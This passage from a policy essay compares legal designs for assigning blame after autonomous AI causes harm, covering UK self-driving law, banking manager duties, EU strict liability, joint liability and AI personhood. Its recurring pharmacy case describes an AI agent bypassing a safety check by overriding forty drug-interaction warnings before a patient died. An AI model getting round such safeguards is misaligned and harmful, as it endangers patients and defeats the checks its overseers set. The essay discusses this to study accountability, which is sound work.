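These surveys show that nurses expect blame, but not how many errors they conceal. *The impact of patient safety culture and the leader coaching behaviour* provides slightly more direct evidence, finding that few nurses intended to report errors, though their intentions may not match what they actually report. The evidence is also mixed. According to *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, hospitals that punish errors have poor reporting, yet some nurses who feared lawsuits reported more errors to protect themselves. Fear may encourage reporting when nurses think hiding an error is riskier than admitting it.

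An AI agent's logs reduce the need for anyone to confess, because they record what the agent did even if the staff are afraid to say. But people still decide which logs to keep, who reads them and whether to pass on a warning. In the pharmacy case, an employee who noticed the forty overridden warnings would have had to report colleagues, and perhaps herself.

### The right person and the wrong one

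Always blaming the individual who could have prevented the harm would solve some of these problems, but not those that come from threatening individuals with blame at all.

| Problem | If blame falls on the right individual | If only the company is liable |
|---|---|---|
| The firm skips a worthwhile safeguard because a user takes the blame | Largely disappears | Disappears if the company bears the full cost and can pay |
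| Staff hide mistakes | Remains | Smaller, unless the company disciplines them |
| Nobody runs a revealing test | Remains if the law punishes only those who knew | Can remain, for the reason Arlen gives |
| Managers are too cautious | Remains | Smaller, because the company also bears the cost of caution |
| Good people avoid safety jobs | Remains | Mostly disappears |

Blaming the wrong person is probably the larger danger with autonomous AI, since the nearest human often has the least control. Punishing that person also has no offsetting benefit, whereas the threat of punishment may lead a manager who controls the safety budget to spend it more wisely. Mock jurors ignored most calculations about deterrence, so courts can't rely on the public's sense of justice to identify the person whose punishment would prevent the next accident.

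Aviation shows that the law can protect people who report incidents honestly without ruling out punishment. Danish aviation staff get immunity if they report an incident within 72 hours, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), but the protection does not cover accidents, gross negligence, sabotage, or drug and alcohol abuse. Excluding accidents makes immunity politically easier, because near misses rarely anger the public. An AI developer's staff could have similar protection for reporting that an agent had bypassed a check, but under the Danish model it would not apply if a patient had died as a result.

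## Legal designs compared

Danish aviation law protects staff who report their own mistakes but still lets prosecutors punish gross negligence. Lawmakers dealing with AI need a similar balance, and they can choose from several designs that already exist or have been proposed by scholars. A design should give the public someone who answers for the harm, and it should leave the party best able to prevent the next accident with a reason to do so.

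### Naming the responsible company in advance

After the crashes in Tempe and Los Angeles, prosecutors had to choose between the person in the car and the company behind it. The UK Parliament tried to make that choice beforehand in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a car may drive itself only once the government has authorised it and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has taken general responsibility for keeping it safe. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances. If nobody in the car could take over, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey.

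The UK Parliament gave the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user doesn't do so in the time allowed. But the car must allow enough time and deal safely with a user's failure to respond. Users also lose their immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

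The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart had recommended the immunity. According to MLex's *Carmakers, software firms must be liable for self-driving vehicles*, they reasoned that users who don't have to pay attention "cannot be prosecuted for failures". The immunity removes much of the trap Elish described for pilots when an autopilot hands over control.

*The Law Commission publishes AV report* (McCormick, 2022) explains that if an automated car drives in a way that would be a crime for a human driver, it becomes a regulatory matter for the company. The government can order the company to prevent similar errors, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and it can withdraw the car's authorisation. Victims don't have to wait for any of this, because an earlier Act, from 2018, gave insurers the job of compensating people injured in accidents involving automated vehicles (Shoosmiths,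 *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*).

For the companies and their managers, the 2024 Act reserves prison for misleading or obstructing the regulator. The gravest of these offences has three elements:

1. The company gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it had to provide.
2. Accurate information would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident.
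3. A car that is driving itself has that kind of incident, which kills or seriously injures someone.

The first element alone is the basic offence, with a maximum of five years in prison. All three together make the aggravated offence, with a maximum of 14 years. Since a company can't go to prison, the government may require it to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for its information. If the company commits the basic offence, the nominated person is guilty too unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Because the aggravated offence builds on the basic one, they seem to risk the longer sentence too. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to or connived in the offence.

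This is a clever way to provide a culprit, because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted what the machine would do. Cruise paid a $500,000 penalty for submitting a false report about its taxi. In Britain, a similar report could send the nominated person to prison for up to five years. The 14-year maximum would not apply, because the pedestrian was injured before the report was made. The burden of proof also discourages deliberate ignorance. A nominated person who passed on a safety claim without checking it would struggle to show that they had taken every reasonable precaution.

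The Act keeps this threat of prison separate from its incident investigations, in which inspectors look for causes and do not aim to establish blame. When staff answer the regulator's questions, prosecutors generally can't use those answers against them, except in a case about false information or obstruction, so an engineer is safer admitting a mistake than hiding it.

The Act is hardest to defend when a car kills a child through its own clear error and the company that made it had told the regulator everything. The child's parents would see no driver in court, and the company would face only regulatory sanctions. Defenders can reply that prosecutors could still charge the company with corporate manslaughter if its management had been bad enough, and that everyone would at least know which company had to answer for the death. But courts have rarely convicted large organisations of corporate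 manslaughter, so many parents would probably find this reply inadequate.

The immunity also doesn't cover people who supervise the car, who are the most likely to become moral crumple zones. Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act would therefore not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, and it doesn't protect drivers who supervise Tesla's Autopilot or the drivers in London's first robotaxi service, in which Wayve's cars carry Uber's passengers. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that these cars have private hire licences, which legally require a human driver. The service did not use a separate permit for driverless services that became available in May.

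Nobody yet knows how well the Act will work, because the government plans to implement it in 2027 (UK government, *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). Its safety principles, which set the standard at the level of a careful and competent human driver, also have to go to Parliament next year (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had started in Europe and that the public wanted more reassurance about the safety of driverless vehicles.

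### Managers who answer for a particular risk

British banking law assigns duties to individual managers before anything goes wrong. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016, when public confidence in regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), it requires firms to divide responsibilities clearly among senior managers and get regulators' approval before appointing them. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the plan before the regime began.

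The regime covers the gap between carelessness that obliges a firm to pay and carelessness that justifies prison, because it can punish an individual for ordinary carelessness without calling them a criminal. It also addresses the *Herald* families' complaint that a board could protect itself by putting nobody in charge of safety. Under a similar rule, the pharmacy chain would have had to name an executive responsible for what its agent could do. That executive would have had to answer when the family asked why forty overridden warnings had alarmed no one.

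Regulators have rarely punished anyone under the regime. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020) reported that the main conduct regulator had opened 34 investigations, closed 11 of them without action and imposed one fine. Most of the firms had joined only in December 2019, so the figures make enforcement look somewhat weaker than it was. But several years later, GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* still found only one penalty, a fine of about £642,000 on Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower.

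A later case is closer to AI. In 2018, TSB bank moved its customers to a new computer system that failed, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier. Managing that risk was his job, even though he had not written the software or intended any harm. The chain's executive would be in a similar position if she had relied on the developer's assurances.

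A small number of fines could mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators seldom pursue them. GRIP quotes a specialist who says directors ignore talk of company fines but "sit up and pay attention" when they might be fined themselves, which is plausible but is one adviser's impression.

The government now wants to halve the regime's burden on firms. It would remove from the statute the requirement to certify less senior staff every year, and let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval. Senior managers would remain individually accountable. Most respondents to its consultation, many of them firms that the regime regulates, supported the changes. Some warned that cutting the number of senior roles too far could leave no one clearly responsible for some risks. By July 2026 the bill was before the House of Lords, and Simmons & Simmons, in its *SMCR+ View*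 (2026), expected it to become law by the end of the year. A rule that lawmakers wrote partly in response to public anger may therefore loosen once the anger fades.

Approval by regulators reduces the risk that a firm will name someone with little power, but it would require officials who understand AI companies well enough to see who makes the decisions. Even with the right person in the job, the agent could kill someone after she had taken every reasonable step. She would then have to explain the death, but nobody could fairly punish her for it.

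### Strict liability with insurance

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm. As under the older American rules on defective products, they don't have to prove that anyone was negligent.

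Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the claim is probably right. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use the Directive.

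In the pharmacy case, the family would argue that people are entitled to expect a pharmacy's agent to respect a warning about dangerous drug combinations. That seems a strong argument, and the developer's long testing would not defeat it. The developer also couldn't reduce what it owed by blaming the pharmacy chain. In most countries it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but developers already know that agents sometimes get around safeguards.

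The Directive mainly covers manufacturers, so a claim against the chain itself would usually depend on national negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let a victim who proved that a company had broken a duty of care ask the court to presume that the breach caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

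American proposals are more varied. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, a point OpenAI disputes in the Florida shooting cases. Paul Ohm's proposal goes further by imposing strict liability for serious injury or death without requiring a defect, which would make the pharmacy death a simple case.

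Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants liability to cover disasters that no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for the most dangerous systems, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages that don't depend on malice or recklessness. Courts would award the punitive damages after an accident that revealed a risk of a much larger one.

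Suppose a system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but if the catastrophe happened, the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for all the damage. If the same flaw is likely to cause ten smaller accidents first, a court could add $10 million to the damages for each. The developer would then have a reason to fix the flaw while it was still solvent.

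The arithmetic depends on the one in 10,000 figure, which no one can reliably estimate. The Phoenix jurors also ignored a much simpler calculation, so a judge or regulator would probably have to set the sum. The word "punitive" could also mislead, because a company might pay punitive damages without deserving punishment, and the public might reasonably take the award as proof that it did.

Bereaved families may object that strict liability lets a company pay and admit nothing, which is a serious complaint if they want a finding of wrongdoing. But unlike workers' compensation, which took away the right to sue, strict liability doesn't have to replace the search for wrongdoing. The European disclosure rules can reveal what a company knew, and prosecutors can still act on it. Strict liability gives the developer a good reason to prevent harm, at least if it can pay or its insurer charges more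 for dangerous systems, but does much less to provide someone to blame.

### Rules against shifting blame

Some recent laws deal with how courts divide responsibility, not with who owes a duty. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was at fault.

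The law bars one argument that might have persuaded a jury, but it leaves the pharmacy chain its best defence, that nobody had seen the agent bypass a check before. It also doesn't prevent blame leakage, because a Californian defendant can still encourage jurors to blame the user or the victim.

Colorado has a rule for dividing fault between companies. Nguyen and colleagues report that a 2026 law, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, covers discrimination claims over important decisions influenced by automated systems. If a bank rejects applicants because of a biased scoring tool, a court would divide the fault between the bank and the tool's developer according to how much each contributed. Each company then has some reason to check the tool. But if each pays only its own share and one is bankrupt, the applicant can't collect that company's share.

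Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception to avoid such losses. When two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a single harm, the victim could collect the full award from any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues point to Nevada and Oregon, which normally make each defendant pay only its own share but keep joint liability for some kinds of pollution.

If the user had no money, one juror's verdict would leave the writer whose manuscript was leaked with only $30,000. The exception would raise that to $75,000. It would also give the deployer more reason to be careful, because a firm that bears 75% of the harm would gain by buying the $200,000 safeguard, while one that bears 30% would not.

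Under joint liability, a deployer found 1% at fault could have to pay all the damages. A deployer might object to this, but a jury would first have to find it careless, and Nguyen and colleagues infer from their experiment that jurors are unlikely to invent carelessness to help a victim. The researchers accept that joint liability would cost small developers more and might slow them down.

The exception also can't help when jurors shift the AI's fault onto the victim, because that reduces his award before anyone pays it. A legislature could address this more directly by requiring the deployer to take legal responsibility for any fault that jurors would otherwise assign to its AI, as an employer does for its staff. That would go further than the exception, since the deployer would be liable even if it had been careful.

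### Punishing the machine

Courts can't convict an AI system, but some scholars think the law should find a way to punish one. Christina Mulligan, in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018), argues that people injured by robots may need revenge on the robot itself, such as seeing it destroyed. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), accept that convicting an AI could publicly condemn what happened to its victims, but conclude that modest changes to the law for humans, such as naming a responsible person for each system, would work better. Britain later did something similar with nominated individuals.

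The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues on more practical grounds that future military robots will make mistakes when they work among people, so they need a mechanism that recognises criticism and changes their behaviour in response. The essay calls this mechanism "machine guilt" and argues that it could work without any capacity for pain. Punishment might then improve the robot. But when today's AI agents cause harm, developers can retrain or restrict them without blaming them, and hardly anyone would see a software update as punishment.

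The essay also cites an experiment as evidence that punishing robots could satisfy people. A robot called Robovie wrongly told players that they had lost a game, and 65% of them held it at least partly accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. But losing a game is much less serious than a death. Holding a robot accountable also doesn't mean that punishing it would satisfy people, and the survey by Lima and colleagues suggests that it wouldn't.

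Other proposals would make an AI system a limited kind of legal person so that courts could take its money. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compare such a system to a ship. Courts have long been able to seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind other companies. They can do this without treating the ship as conscious. Leibo and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its funds or "arrest" its software.

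A company might abuse legal personhood by giving a dangerous agent its own legal identity and very little money. The victim could then recover money only from the agent, and the developer would have less reason to make it safe. Leibo and colleagues partly address this problem, because they see personhood as most useful for agents whose owner is dead or impossible to identify. A legislature could limit personhood to such agents, or require every agent that has it to carry insurance. But OpenAI's agents and Cruise's taxis had wealthy owners who were easy to find, and in such cases personhood does little except help the owner avoid paying. Some American states, including Idaho and Utah, have ruled out personhood for AI altogether.

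### Inquiries, explanations and apologies

People often want more than punishment after an injury. In *Why Do People Sue Doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent and two colleagues surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action in Britain. Besides compensation, many wanted an explanation and assurance that the same thing wouldn't happen to anyone else.

In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), Jennifer Robbennolt asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had hit them and then offered to settle their claim. Without an apology, 52% said they would accept the offer. This rose to 73% if the cyclist apologised and took responsibility, but fell to 35% if he only expressed sympathy. The last result matters for companies because their lawyers often prefer to express regret without admitting fault.

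People who accept a settlement may still want to see someone punished. Randomised trials in London and Canberra give more direct evidence about that wish. Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and colleagues reported in 2005 that crime victims who had the chance to meet the offender, usually to hear an explanation and an apology, had less desire for violent revenge than victims whose cases went through the courts in the usual way. But those offenders had admitted a crime, and after an autonomous AI causes a death, there may be nobody who can honestly admit to having caused it.

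A chief executive may be the best substitute, because Tang and Gray found that apologies work better for companies that have a prominent one. The executive would have to admit something specific, such as having let the agent bypass safety checks. That admission could be expensive in court, so companies would need some protection for making it.

Protecting apologies is not enough by itself to reduce lawsuits. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence, but Benjamin McMichael and colleagues (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws did not reduce the number of lawsuits. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied a University of Michigan hospital system that began to disclose errors, apologise and offer compensation, and found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison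 group, and the money may have mattered more than the apology.

Public inquiries have an even weaker record of ending the demand for punishment. The Sheen inquiry severely criticised the *Herald*'s owners within months of the sinking, but the families campaigned for another twenty years. The seven-year inquiry into the Grenfell fire named many organisations that had failed, but people still demanded criminal charges. An inquiry may even increase the wish to punish, because it gives people reasons to be angry. That isn't an argument against holding one when somebody has done wrong. When nobody has, a credible, independent account may be the only way to persuade people of that. Both British inquiries found serious failures, so neither shows how people would respond to a finding that nobody was at fault.

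### Combining the designs

| Design | Who answers to the public | Reason to prevent harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible company named in advance | A registered company, and an individual if safety information is false | Strong for the company; leaves supervising drivers exposed | An honest company may face no criminal charge after a death |
| Duties on named managers | One manager for each area of risk | Strong if regulators enforce the duties; may cause too much caution | Few penalties so far |
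| Strict liability with insurance | A company that pays | Strong if the company can pay or its insurer monitors it | No finding of wrongdoing |
| Rules against shifting blame | Nobody new | Stronger with joint liability | Jurors can still shift fault to the victim |
| Punishing the AI | A machine | Weak, and weaker still if it shields the owner | People expect little from it |
| Inquiry, explanation and apology | An executive who explains | Depends on whether anyone acts on the findings | Little evidence from deaths without a culprit |

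No single design passes both tests, but several work well together. The best combination would probably start with compulsory insurance and joint strict liability for developers and deployers, so that neither could gain by blaming the other or the user. Each company would name a manager who controlled what its AI agents were allowed to do and was accountable for its safety information. Lying to the regulator would be a crime. Independent investigators would publish the causes of serious accidents without assigning blame. Users with no real control over the system would have immunity.

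In the pharmacy case, the woman's family would receive compensation without having to prove negligence. Investigators would explain why the agent bypassed the check, and the chain's named manager would have to account publicly for the forty overridden warnings. The pharmacist would be safe from prosecution. If the manager had known about the warnings and concealed them from the regulator, prosecutors could charge her because she had a guilty mind. If she had merely been careless, the regulator could fine her or ban her from similar jobs.

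If everyone had been honest and careful, nobody would be punished. Some people would still be angry, and the law could satisfy them only by punishing someone who didn't deserve it. The combination would make it easier to defend punishing nobody, because the public would know what had happened and that the people in charge had answered for it.

Parts of this combination could interfere with each other. Staff may not distinguish between an investigator who never assigns blame and a regulator who can send their manager to prison, and they may stay silent with both. Britain's limits on how prosecutors can use staff's answers should help with this. A named manager who fears a ban could also make the agent too cautious, and strict liability does little about that unless patients who go without their medicine can also claim compensation.

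The largest gap in the evidence is whether a conviction for deceiving the regulator would satisfy people who are angry about a death. Britain's law on automated vehicles partly depends on this, but no experiment has tested it. Researchers could describe the same fatal AI error to several groups, change only what followed (a payment, a manager's public explanation, a ban, or a conviction for false information), and measure how much each group still wanted to punish someone, and whom. Testing whether duties on named managers make firms safer would be harder, because Britain introduced them for all its banks at once and left no similar banks for comparison. A regulator could learn more by applying such duties to some AI developers a year before the others and comparing the two groups' incident reports.
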